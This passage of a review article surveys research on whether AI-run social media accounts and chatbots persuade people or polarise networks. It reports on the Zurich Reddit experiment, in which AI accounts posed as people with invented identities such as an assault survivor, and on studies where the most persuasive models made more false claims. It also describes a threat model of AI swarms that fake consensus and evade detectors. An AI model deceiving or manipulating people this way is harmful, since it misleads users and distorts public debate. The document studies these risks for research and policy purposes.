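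These objections limit what the null results show, but they are not evidence of an effect. Someone who thinks the agency swung votes through Facebook would still have to explain why its posts there worked so much better than its tweets. The argument about distrust is more plausible, because it doesn't require a few posts to compete with everything else voters saw.

### The missing evidence on AI-run accounts

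None of these studies was designed to measure the effects of AI-run accounts. Such accounts can argue with people individually, whereas most of the Russian posts in Eady and colleagues' data reached people as retweets. Experiments can test whether these one-on-one arguments persuade people, but not how often they happen in a real campaign or who takes part.

One field study covers an AI-run account, CommentRobot, on the Chinese social network Weibo. INFORMS's *Research Finds AI-Powered Bots Increase Social Media Post Engagement* describes an analysis of more than 106,000 posts by 64,000 users in January 2024, which examined what happened when CommentRobot replied to a user for the first time. Its comments increased engagement with the posts but did not make users more active overall. The researchers did not measure opinions, and CommentRobot was not a political campaign.

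To repeat Eady and colleagues' study with AI-run accounts, researchers would need a reliable list of those accounts, the contents of people's feeds, and surveys from before and after exposure. Volunteers could share their feeds through a browser extension, as Pangram's users did, and answer the surveys. Twitter supplied the list of accounts for 2016, and researchers would again need the platform's help to identify those run by AI, because detectors can't yet do so reliably from outside.

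## Experiments on whether AI accounts persuade

Bail and colleagues had called it highly unethical to test persuasion by sending troll-style messages to real users. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a University of Zurich team ran a similar experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community of almost 4 million. The team's AI-run accounts posed as people and argued with users, without telling the users or the moderators.

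### The Zurich experiment

On r/ChangeMyView, someone who has posted an opinion awards a "delta", named after the mathematical symbol for change, to any reply convincing enough to make them reconsider. The Zurich team used deltas as its measure of persuasion and reported interim results in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*

The team's software selected posts that a language model could answer without information about anything after 2023. It then randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. For a generic reply, the model was given only the post. For a personalised reply, another model predicted the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments, and the writing model used these predictions. Community-style replies came from a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o trained further on comments that had earned deltas.

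For every post, the software generated 16 drafts. A language model judged them in a knockout tournament, and a researcher checked that nothing harmful went out. The account published the winner after a random delay of ten minutes to three hours.

The accounts commented on 1,061 posts. More than half of these later disappeared from Reddit, and the team excluded them, leaving a sample of 478.

| Type of comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% interval |
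|---|---:|---:|
| Personalised AI | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic AI | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| Community-style AI | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human | 3% | 2% to 3% |

Replies tailored to guesses about the posters' personal details did about as well as generic ones. The team also reported that no user said they suspected AI had written the comments.

### How much the Zurich result shows

Leaving out deleted posts may have exaggerated the AI accounts' success. Someone who deletes a post soon after writing it has little time to award a delta, so the 478 remaining posts probably came from people who were more willing to stay and argue. The team did not say whether it had also left deleted posts out of the human figure. If it hadn't, the comparison favoured the AI accounts.

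Suppose the three groups were the same size and, at worst, none of the 583 missing posts earned a delta. The AI accounts would then have earned about 70 deltas from 1,061 posts, or 6.6%, which is still more than twice the human rate. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports final totals that give a similar rate, with 137 deltas from 1,783 comments, or 7.7%. The AI accounts may therefore have earned deltas at two or three times the human rate, rather than the three to six times the team reported.

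The comparison with humans also has problems. The team randomised which kind of AI reply a post received, but not whether the reply came from an AI or a human. People chose which posts to answer, and some of their comments were probably one-line remarks or repeated an argument someone else had already made. A fairer comparison is with users who had written at least 30 comments in the previous year. The personalised replies' success rate would have put them in about the top 1% of that group. But those users also chose which posts to answer, and their comments weren't each selected as the best of 16 drafts, as the AI replies were.

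The human rate of 3% is measured per comment, so the share of posters who changed their minds can be higher. If a post gets 30 direct replies and the poster awards one delta, the rate is about 3% even though the poster reconsidered. The AI comments competed in the same crowded threads, so this affects the interpretation of the percentages more than the comparison between AI and human comments.

The results describe a whole system that chooses among 16 drafts, rather than a typical chatbot reply. An influence operation could easily copy that selection step. It would find it harder to have someone read every comment from thousands of accounts, as a researcher did here, although that check was meant to prevent harm rather than to improve the arguments.

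The main reason not to apply the 17% or 18% to social media in general is that people come to r/ChangeMyView to hear the other side, and its rules require every direct reply to challenge the post. A delta can also mark a small concession, and the team did not ask posters weeks later what they believed. The software had also skipped posts that required knowledge of recent events, which political campaigns usually draw on.

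Some of the accounts' success may have come from lying about who they were. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the comments after the moderators released them. In 43%, the account claimed its own identity or background, and about 65% appealed to personal experience. One account posed as a male survivor of sexual assault and another as a former surrogate mother. They also report that over two-thirds claimed or targeted an identity, but this count includes comments that merely mention a group, such as teenagers.

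In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation, which deceives them. By that standard, the Zurich experiment measured a mixture of the two, since a reader can check an argument about surrogacy but not a stranger's claim to have been a surrogate.

### The dispute over consent

The moderators revealed the experiment on 26 April 2025 and complained to the university. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* reports that they objected to the invented identities and to the manipulation of people who had not agreed to take part. The researchers apologised for breaking the community's rule against AI comments, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it and that disclosure would have made the study impossible.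 They had also falsely told the models that the users had given informed consent.

The university formally warned the lead researcher but considered the risks minimal and the findings important. Reddit banned the accounts and prepared legal demands. The university then told 404 Media that the team would not publish, and the researchers said they had permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The interim abstract will therefore probably remain the fullest account of the results, and other researchers can't use the team's data to check the missing posts or the human comparison.

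### Chatbots in controlled experiments

Other researchers have tested AI persuasion on volunteers, whom they can ask about their views before and after a conversation. In the largest of these studies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025, published in *Science*), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recruited 76,977 British adults and had 19 language models argue for positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their answers with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

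On average, the conversations lasted nine minutes and moved people by 9.4 points. Participants who had initially disagreed with the model's position moved by an average of 15.2 points. The researchers estimated that a system combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would move people by 15.9 points overall and those who initially disagreed by 26.5.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether chatbots could persuade voters in a study published in *Nature* in December 2025. In the study, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). On average, support for the model's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100. The effect was larger among people who had opposed the candidate. Trump supporters moved almost 4 points towards Harris, and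 Harris supporters moved more than 2 points towards Trump, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*.

The effects were much larger outside the American presidential race. Chatbots moved voters' ratings of candidates by around 10 points in Canada (about 1,500 participants) and Poland (2,100). In Massachusetts, they shifted opinions on legalising psychedelic drugs by at least 10 points. This may be partly because most Americans had firm opinions about Trump by late 2024, while fewer had probably thought much about psychedelics.

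About a third of the shift in Lin and colleagues' study remained a month later, as did 36% to 42% of the shift from conversations with GPT-4o in Hackenburg and colleagues' first experiment.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by a partly different team, compared newer models with human persuaders on ten British policy questions. Participants weren't told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. Across the first two experiments, the models shifted participants' views by 13.9 points. Elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, managed 8.3 points, even though they had chosen the issues, researched them for pay and could win up to £1,000. Coaching against the AI that had beaten them raised their result only to 9.7 points.

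In September 2026 the team surveyed participants again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among the people who answered, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. At least some of the change was probably real, because participants who had only given the answers they thought the researchers wanted would have had little reason to repeat them months later.

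The models could also influence what people did. In another experiment, participants chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence. When participants received a new bonus about four and a half months later, the team detected no remaining effect from either.

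### Facts, true and false

In the 2025 experiments, the model was most persuasive when told to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. That instruction moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Instructions to tell stories or appeal to the person's moral values worked less well. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

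Personalising the argument added only about 0.4 points, which fits the small difference between the personalised and generic replies in Zurich. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. These results suggest that an operator would gain little from tailoring messages to personal data (microtargeting), a common focus of fears about AI propaganda.

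Training mattered more. In one method, the system generated at least 12 possible replies and sent the one that a second model predicted would persuade best, much as the Zurich software chose among its drafts. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, about the same as a much larger commercial model from August 2024. An operator therefore doesn't need the newest model from a leading AI company or that company's permission.

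The most persuasive set-ups were less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model, checked against professional fact-checkers, to rate 466,769 claims. In the average set-up, 16% of claims were inaccurate, compared with nearly 30% in the most persuasive ones. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

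False claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the team told a model to make up information, its accuracy fell slightly but its persuasiveness did not rise. A model that has to produce 25 claims in a few minutes may run out of accurate ones. In the 2026 experiments, participants were almost as likely to believe their partner had been truthful when many of its claims were wrong. In Lin and colleagues' study, models supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones, although all had instructions to stick to facts.

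### When people resist

Arguments can also make people hold their views more firmly. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 336 Americans discuss defence spending with one of three chatbots. All three gave the same facts, but one appealed to values that favoured a cut, one to values that favoured an increase, and one was neutral.

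On average, the two slanted chatbots moved people in the intended direction. But a third of conservatives resisted the chatbot that favoured a cut, and over half of liberals resisted the one that favoured an increase. Those who resisted became firmer in their original positions. A clash between the chatbot's values and the person's own seems to have triggered this, rather than an extreme opinion.

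The study was small and exploratory, and covered only one issue. Another 178 people started it but dropped out or did not complete the required six exchanges. Some people give a stronger answer the second time for no particular reason, so the shares whose views hardened mean little unless they are higher than the shares among similar people who talked to the neutral chatbot.

The larger studies suggest that such resistance is not the usual response. In the 2026 experiments, 48% of the people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI. But a minority may move the other way even when the average shifts toward the AI's position, and that might be enough for an operator who wants to inflame an argument rather than win it.

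### From a willing conversation to a passing post

A chatbot in an experiment has advantages that an account on X lacks. The participants have agreed to talk, the researchers pay them to finish, and no one else interrupts. Participants in Lin and colleagues' study also knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). On a social network, people can scroll past a post, block its author or read a dozen replies that contradict it.

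Message length also makes a difference. In the 2026 experiments, the AI normally answered almost instantly with messages of about 300 words. When the researchers restricted it to the debaters' pace, about 50 words every minute and a half, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. An ordinary post on X is about 50 words long, so an AI-run account there would lose much of the models' advantage over people, though it could still post in far more places than any debater.

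The table compares the formats in the two studies by Hackenburg's teams. The studies used different models and issues, so small gaps between the rows may have causes other than format.

| What participants did | Average shift in points |
|---|---:|
| Read one 200-word message by GPT-4o (2025) | About 7 |
| Talked with GPT-4o (2025) | About 10 |
| Talked with an AI restricted to short, slow messages (2026) | About 10 |
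| Talked with an unrestricted AI (2026) | About 14 |

A single message had about 70% of the effect of a conversation with the same model, and Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for interaction. The back-and-forth therefore explains only part of the gap between these experiments and social media. Most of the gap probably comes from attention, since the people who moved by 7 points had to read all 200 words, while users may look at a post in their feed for only a second.

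Whether people know they are talking to AI may also affect how persuasive it is. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which a language model wrote all the replies but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to convince a machine. An AI-run account that poses as a person would lose this advantage. The experiments used everyday topics, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, and people may react differently to a machine that argues about a contested issue such as abortion.

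An obvious political slant may also make an account less persuasive. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to talk people out of economic misconceptions and was less persuasive when they thought it was politically biased. Many of the fake accounts that investigators have found display their politics in their names and profiles.

Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, compared the persuasive effect of an experimental conversation with that of everyday chatbot use. He gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used an ordinary chatbot but had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

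The single open conversation shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, while eight weeks of quiet persuasion shifted them by 0.034, less than a tenth as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts correspond to 21 percentage points and 1 percentage point. If the groups were about equal in size, the margin of error was up to about 0.09 standard deviations, so the quiet persuasion may have had no effect. Even at the upper end of that margin, its effect would have been about a third as large as that of the open conversation.

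People probably don't bring up economic policy with a chatbot very often, which would explain much of the difference. An AI-run account can start the argument by replying to anyone who mentions the subject. But it would be a stranger to them, whereas Kalla's participants had chosen to ask the chatbot for help.

Experiments in ordinary feeds are rare, and the available one tested something much simpler than political argument. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave Reddit awards to users of 12 advice and general-knowledge communities. Some awards came from an account labelled as a bot and others from one that looked human. Each came with a short message that either praised the user or said they had won a lottery. The study covered 2,442 posts and comments, including a group that got no award.

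None of the awards made people post more over the next 12 hours. Lottery awards from the bot seemed to make them post less, but the researchers tested many comparisons without correcting for chance. The experiment suggests that simple nudges from bots have little effect on people's behaviour. The researchers note that it does not rule out stronger effects from accounts that can hold a conversation.

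### Reach, effect and persistence

To estimate what a campaign does to a whole population, researchers need to combine how many people it reaches with how much it changes them and how long the change lasts:

average lasting shift = share of people reached × effect on those reached × share of the effect that lasts

The Zurich accounts persuaded an impressive share of the posters they answered, but they earned 137 deltas, which users award to comments that change their view, in a community of almost 4 million. That is about one delta for every 29,000 members. Other people read the comments too, and nobody measured whether the comments changed their minds.

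The next table applies the formula to two sets of illustrative inputs. The reach figures are invented. People might expect an effect of roughly 1 point from a political advertisement, and the AI restricted to short messages achieved about 10 points. The persistence figures are rounded from the surveys after 5 to 10 months (low) and after one month (high).

| Input | Low | High |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of people reached | 1% | 20% |
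| Effect on those reached | 1 point | 10 points |
| Share of the effect that lasts | 15% | 40% |
| Average lasting shift | 0.0015 points | 0.8 points |

The high result is more than 500 times the low one, although each input alone might seem reasonable. The high case is also much harder to achieve than it looks, because a 10-point effect requires a real conversation. In a country with 10 million adults, 2 million would have to spend several minutes arguing with AI-run accounts. A network of 40,000 accounts could manage that with 50 conversations each, but it would be harder to find 2 million people willing to take part.

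More realistic campaigns would probably have a large audience or a large effect on each person, but not both. If 20% of people saw the posts but moved by only 1 point, the average shift after a month would be 0.08 points. If 1% had a conversation that moved them by 10 points, the average shift after a month would be 0.04 points.

Audiences on real networks range from almost nobody to millions of viewers, so campaigns are likely to differ far more in reach than in skill at arguing. Hackenburg and colleagues make the same point about digital content in general. Reaching people also costs money. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates from simulations that AI could persuade a voter for $48 to $74, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. Most people would not call that saving revolutionary, though the estimate predates the models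 in the 2026 experiments.

A voter's rating of a candidate can shift without changing their vote. Someone who goes from 20 to 24 out of 100 on a candidate will almost certainly still vote for the opponent. Lin and colleagues moved American voters' ratings of Harris and Trump much less than other researchers have moved opinions on single policies. An average shift of 0.8 points could matter in a very close election if the people who moved were undecided, but would hardly matter if they were firm supporters of one side.

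The formula also leaves out rival campaigns, which might cancel each other's effects, and repeated contact, which might increase a campaign's effect. It assumes that each account influences people separately, but a thousand accounts that agree may also influence people by looking like a majority. Experiments with one chatbot and one person cannot measure that effect.

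## Whether many fake voices shift opinion or polarise a network

An account can influence people without making a good argument. If hundreds of AI-run accounts reply "finally, someone said it", a reader may conclude that the opinion is popular. An operator who relies on this needs enough posts in the right places but doesn't need to hold long conversations.

### How a false majority could spread

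People rarely know what the public thinks, so they guess from the posts, replies and likes they see. Some then move towards what looks like the majority view, and others stop saying what they think. Either reaction changes what the next reader sees, so real people start to spread the false impression that fake accounts created.

Suppose 20 people reply to a post about rent control, 8 in favour and 12 against. An operator adds 10 AI-run replies in favour, which raises apparent support from 40% to 60%. If four opponents then decide they are outnumbered and delete their replies, apparent support rises to 69% without anyone having changed their mind.

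People might move towards an apparent majority because they assume the others are probably right, or because they want to fit in or avoid the social consequences of disagreeing. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) calls the first informational conformity and the second normative conformity. Anonymous strangers probably exert less normative pressure than a group of friends would.

When people who feel outnumbered go quiet, their side looks smaller to everyone else, which can lead more of them to go quiet. Researchers call this a spiral of silence. The Star's *How social bots tip the scales in public debate on social media* (2019) describes a University of Duisburg-Essen simulation of 1,000 virtual users, in which a small number of bots could change which opinion seemed dominant. The simulation assumes that people go quiet when they feel outnumbered, so it can't show whether real users do.

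A false majority also makes real opinions less informative, because people no longer form them independently. Suppose 101 people answer a yes-or-no question and each has a 60% chance of being right. If they answer independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time, because mistakes tend to cancel out. If 21 of them instead repeat a false answer they picked up from bots, the majority is right less than 30% of the time, even though the other 80 still have a 60% chance each.

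### Opinion, hostility and the perceived majority

A false majority could have three effects, which people often confuse. Most directly, it could change what people think others believe (the perceived majority). It might also change their own opinion about a policy, or how much they dislike the other side (affective polarisation).

Someone who opposes rent control might read the thread above and decide that most of her city supports it, without changing her own opinion. If she also comes to despise the supporters, affective polarisation has risen even though the two sides are no further apart on rents. Bots could even bring policy opinions closer together while making people angrier.

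The two studies of Russia's Internet Research Agency found no detectable effect on policy views or polarisation, but neither measured how common people thought a view was among other Americans. The agency could therefore have changed which views people thought most Americans held without either study detecting it. If such false impressions had changed many votes, the effect should still have shown up in the 2016 voting results.

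### The argument about AI swarms

The most prominent warning about false majorities is *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a policy paper in *Science* that reports no new experiment. It defines a swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, and pursue shared goals while varying what they say. The agents also adapt to people's responses, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. Filippo Menczer, who helped find the fox8 botnet, is one of the paper's 22 authors.

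They list five advances that would make swarms more capable than older botnets. The right-hand column gives the nearest evidence from the campaigns and experiments described in earlier sections.

| Capability | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|
| Coordinating thousands of personas in real time | The New York Times reported networks of thousands of agent-run profiles in September 2026 |
| Mapping social networks and entering receptive communities | PRISONBREAK's operators posted in large communities on X, but nothing shows that AI chose them |
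| Varying text, pictures and timing to escape detectors | Botometer missed practically all of the fox8 accounts |
| Testing many versions of a message and spreading the winners | The Zurich software picked the best of 16 drafts, but a model judged them, not readers |
| Staying in a community around the clock for long periods | Operators of pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts appeared to reuse old accounts for new campaigns |

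Schroeder and colleagues' central claim is that a swarm could fake a consensus. Its accounts would post the same message in separate communities, adapting it to each one's style, and like one another's posts. A reader who saw the message among both conservatives and progressives might think the two groups had come to agree independently. They also describe a harsher way to silence opponents, in which thousands of personas send a politician or journalist tailored abuse that looks spontaneous.

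Much of this is projection, and the article labels it as such. It treats as documented that language models have shifted deep-seated beliefs in the laboratory, that deepfakes appeared in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, and that simple botnets already repeat messages to simulate consensus. It also describes "Pravda", a pro-Kremlin network of websites that seems to publish for the crawlers that collect text for language models rather than for human readers.

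They call the harms to democracy "conditional claims that may materialize", especially where platforms' ranking systems, advertising markets and moderation reward coordinated messages. The agent-run networks reported in September 2026 worked across several platforms with little human oversight, which makes those parts of the definition less speculative. Nobody has shown that those networks made a view look popular to a large audience.

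The article also names forces that could work against swarms. People are becoming more sceptical of unverified content, some are moving to smaller communities, and others rely more on accountable news outlets. Platforms also have a reason to intervene, because they would lose money if users left in disgust. But the article predicts that platforms will aim for the level of fakery that keeps people engaged, rather than try to eliminate it. The defences it proposes include continuous monitoring for suspicious coordination, optional labels for posts that probably come from a swarm, and ranking rules that discount artificial likes.

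Schroeder and colleagues state as a fact that citizens update their opinions according to peer norms more than evidence. This important step in the argument has little support, and they cite no study for it at that point. In the one-to-one experiments, models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with facts. Participants had no crowd to conform to, so these results don't refute the claim, but they are a reason to want direct evidence for it.

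### Three chatbots that agree

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, tested what happens when several AI agents take the same side. They put 127 people from Britain and the United States into group chats with three agents based on GPT-4o. Each person discussed one question of fact and one of values, such as a policy preference, and rated their opinion and confidence before the chat and after each of its four rounds.

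Some participants had all three agents disagree with them throughout, and others had only one. In a third group, one agent disagreed at first and the other two joined it in the third and fourth rounds.

On factual questions, the unanimous agents changed people's opinions the fastest and the most, and people quickly became more confident. In the group where the agents changed sides one by one, confidence rose later but lasted. Lee and Lee suggest that people experienced the growing agreement as accumulating evidence.

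On questions of value, the differences between the groups were smaller and less consistent. Opinions on these questions also moved about 7 points less on a 100-point scale than opinions on factual questions. Many political disputes are about values, so a false majority may influence them less, but it might still help to spread a false claim about crime or vaccines.

The results are clearest for how far opinions moved, regardless of direction. On the measure that included direction, the difference in effect between the unanimous agents and those that changed sides narrowly missed statistical significance. People who faced three opponents probably read more opposing arguments than people who faced one, so the number of voices may not explain the whole difference.

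Some participants became firmer in their original view. When the agents sounded repetitive or scripted, people often suspected coordinated pressure and resisted it. An operator who posts the same slogan from 500 accounts could therefore strengthen opposition, which is one reason a swarm's ability to vary its wording might matter.

Earlier experiments with robots gave mixed results. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes two that adapted Solomon Asch's test, in which people went along with a group's obviously wrong answers. Only one of the two found significant conformity to robots. A third experiment found that children conformed to a group of robots while adults tended to resist. In another, watching a robot persuade a second agent changed people's liking for a topic more than direct persuasion did. Two fake accounts might similarly influence bystanders more by staging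 an argument in front of them than by replying to them.

### A comment bot on Weibo

Gao, Zhang and Lysyakov's *Does Social Bot Help Socialize?* (2025) provides the best field evidence that an AI-run account can draw attention to other people's posts. It studies CommentRobot, a bot that Weibo runs openly and that users can summon by tagging its account. According to Gies Business' *Platforms launch chatbots to help users ‘socialize’, but do they work?* (2025), the bot responds only about 40% of the time because it is busy with other users. This let the researchers compare posts it answered with posts it didn't.

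INFORMS reports that posts with a bot comment received 23% more comments and 11% more likes. Much of the extra discussion was between people rather than with the bot. The effect was larger when the bot's comments were relevant and included social cues, such as an opinion or emotional support. But people who received bot comments did not post more afterwards.

CommentRobot tended to favour posts by less active users instead of choosing posts at random, so Gao and colleagues also ran an online experiment. In it, 348 active Weibo users saw posts with a bot comment, a human comment or no comment. Both kinds of comment made people more willing to like or comment on the post, and their effects did not differ significantly.

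This suggests that activity on a post attracts more activity, even when it is started by an account that is openly a bot. An operator could use such comments to draw activity to posts that support its side, and a ranking system that favours posts with more engagement might then show them to more people. But many posts in the study were ordinary chat or requests for the bot to say something, and people may respond differently to comments on a political dispute.

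Awards, a more passive signal, seem to have less effect. In their Reddit experiment, Oda and colleagues also found that awards did not increase the votes and replies that recipients got from other users on later posts, whether the award came from an apparent bot or an apparent person.

### A network of people and Grok agents

In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) gave each position in a 5 × 5 grid a statement about whether red meat causes cancer and heart disease. The upper half started with statements that it does, and the lower half with statements that it doesn't.

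In each of eight rounds, a new participant took over each position. The participant read the previous statements from that position and its neighbours, chose the one the group would most likely agree with, and rewrote it to reflect the group's views better. Nobody knew whether a statement came from a person or an AI. One network was all people, another was half people and half agents based on xAI's Grok-4-Fast, and others were all Grok agents.

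A language model then coded each statement as 1 (meat is harmful), −1 (it isn't) or 0 (neutral or mixed). The measure of polarisation was the variance of these codes:

polarisation = average of (code − mean code)²

An even split between 1 and −1 scores 1, and complete agreement scores 0. The researchers' example of a starting grid has 14 statements on one side and 11 on the other, which gives a score of about 0.99.

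| Network | Final polarisation | Number of runs |
|---|---:|---:|
| People only | 0.45 | 1 |
| AI only | 0.36 (average) | 21 |
| Half people, half AI | 0.20 | 1 |

The mixed network was the least polarised at the end, and neighbouring statements also agreed most there. But its score was low partly because no statements denying the harm of red meat remained, only neutral ones and ones affirming it. A split of 18 statements of one kind and 7 of the other would give a score of 0.20. If an operator's bots drove every dissenting view out of a discussion, polarisation would fall by this measure.

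The difference may also be due to chance. The published interval for the AI-only average implies that single runs varied with a standard deviation of about 0.3, more than the 0.25 gap between the mixed and human networks. If networks with people vary as much, one run of each can't show which kind polarises less. Gaubert and colleagues call the results preliminary and plan more runs.

The task encouraged agreement because participants had to write what the group would accept, not what they believed. When the team asked Grok agents for their own opinions instead, final polarisation in the AI-only networks was 0.57, up from 0.36. An operator who wanted to divide people would also give its agents different instructions. The experiment therefore can't show that AI-run accounts calm political arguments, and it did not measure whether anyone disliked the other side.

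### How many agents it takes

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied the share of AI agents in a group. Members described the same abstract shape in each of 40 rounds, each time with a random partner. After each round, they saw their partner's description and how similar it was to their own. The researchers then measured how similar the group's final descriptions were.

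| Share of AI agents | Final similarity | Which side moved further towards the other |
|---:|---:|---|
| None | 0.70 | Not applicable |
| 12.5% | 0.75 | Agents, though not significantly |
| 33.3% | 0.53 | People |
| 50% | 0.59 | People |
| 75% | 0.73 | People |

A few agents slightly helped people agree, but agents disrupted agreement when they made up a third or half of the group. When they made up three-quarters, the group agreed again, mostly using the agents' words. People in groups with few agents settled on words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while groups dominated by agents used words such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical".

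The agents had an advantage because they came from the same model and described the shape similarly from the start. When they made up 33.3% of the group, they supplied about 61% of the words in the final shared vocabulary. When the researchers told the agents to stick more firmly to their own descriptions, the group agreed less, but the agents had more influence on how it thought about the shape. An operator's accounts would probably also stick to their positions, so they might disrupt a discussion more easily than win it.

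People at first resisted descriptions from partners they took to be AI, but resisted them less as those descriptions became common in the group. A group naming a shape has little reason to prefer one name to another, though, unlike people in a political argument, who start with a side. A third of the group is also a high share, above even Cyabra's highest estimate of inauthentic replies in the Georgia governor's race, which was 1 in 4.

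### One bot in a simulated network

Experiments with people can follow only small groups, so researchers also simulate larger networks. The results depend heavily on the rule the simulation assumes for how people change their minds. In the standard averaging model, named after the statistician Morris DeGroot, each person repeatedly adopts an average of the opinions around them. *Granular DeGroot Dynamics* (2021) shows that under this rule, a single bot that never changes its opinion will eventually bring everyone in a connected network to share that opinion. Real networks contain many stubborn accounts and haven't all converged on one opinion, so the rule leaves out something important.

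Keijzer and Mäs (2021), in *The strength of weak bots*, used a rule under which people mostly listen to those who resemble them. Their network had 144 simulated people in a ring, each connected to the 12 nearest others. Each person held three beliefs, with three possible values for each. When one person sent another a belief, the chance of adoption equalled the share of beliefs they already had in common:

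chance of adoption = beliefs in common / 3

Two people who agree on two of the three beliefs therefore have a two-thirds chance of agreeing on the last one, and two who agree on nothing never influence each other. Keijzer and Mäs added one bot with fixed beliefs, including one that nobody else held at the start. They varied how many people the bot was connected to and how often it posted, then counted how many people held that belief once the network had settled.

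Bots with fewer connections and less activity spread a belief further. A more active bot quickly converts its contacts to all its beliefs. Those contacts then have too little in common with their other friends to influence them. A less active bot changes its contacts slowly, so they stay similar enough to their friends to pass the belief on.

When the bot sent 15% of all messages, raising its connections from 5% of people to 95% cut adoption of the belief among people not directly linked to the bot from 79% to 4%. These figures seem to be shares of the whole network. Adoption among direct contacts rose from 5% to 73% because there were more of them, so total adoption fell only from about 84% to 77%. Adoption differed more when the bot's activity varied too. Keijzer and Mäs's best-fitting regression implies about 94% adoption for the least active, least connected bot and 56% for the most active,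 best connected one.

Even the least successful of these bots converted about half of the people in its simulated network, far more than any known campaign has. The simulated people have no other source of information, never think an issue through for themselves, and keep talking until no opinion can change any further. The network also has only one bot, with no rivals and no platform to remove it. The "quiet" bot still sent 5% of all messages, more than seven times as many as the average person.

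Keijzer and Mäs found the same pattern when people posted to all their contacts at once, when links ran in only one direction, and in several other types of network. The result is therefore less likely to come from one odd choice in the model, but they still call it a largely untested hypothesis. It is best taken as a warning that a study that looks only at the people a bot contacts directly, as many do, could miss most of the bot's effect.

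### Simulated people

Simulated people who follow a one-line rule are crude. Many researchers now use language models to simulate the users instead, giving each an invented or borrowed personality and letting them read and answer one another's posts. These simulations look more realistic, but their results are useful only if the opinions the models express change in the way people's opinions do.

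Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, tested how well language models simulate a single belief update. They asked 391 people in Britain for their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs, before and after reading three Reddit comments on each subject. Six language models then simulated each participant, using the person's demographic details, personality scores and initial opinion.

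When the simulations started from people's real opinions, five of the six models had no significant overall bias in either direction. Their errors for individuals were still large, averaging 0.64 to 0.90 points on a five-point scale. In all six models, simulated opinions changed more often than people's did but by smaller amounts, and most models gave too many neutral answers. The models' rankings of which comments were most convincing had almost no correlation with those of the people they simulated.

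When the models also had to estimate the starting opinions, none of the six matched the final opinions. This is a serious problem for simulations with many rounds, because each round starts from the opinions the last one produced. The simulated public would probably move further from a real one with every round, which Pohl and colleagues call simulation drift. They tested only one round, so they inferred the drift rather than observing it.

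A second comparison is more relevant to false majorities. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models replay an experiment in which 341 people rated statements about immigration or oil and fuel, saw other people's ratings and could then change their own. The changes people made had a correlation of about 0.32 with the gap between their original rating and the average rating they saw. The correlation was higher in 11 of the 12 models, significantly so in eight, and reached 0.55 in one.

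Models that conform more than people do would make a swarm look more powerful than it is. Their tendency to give neutral answers could also hide polarisation among real users, who hold more extreme views. These errors may not cancel out, and using a more capable model doesn't necessarily remove them. In Pohl and colleagues' test, a lightweight Gemini model did at least as well as a much larger Claude model.

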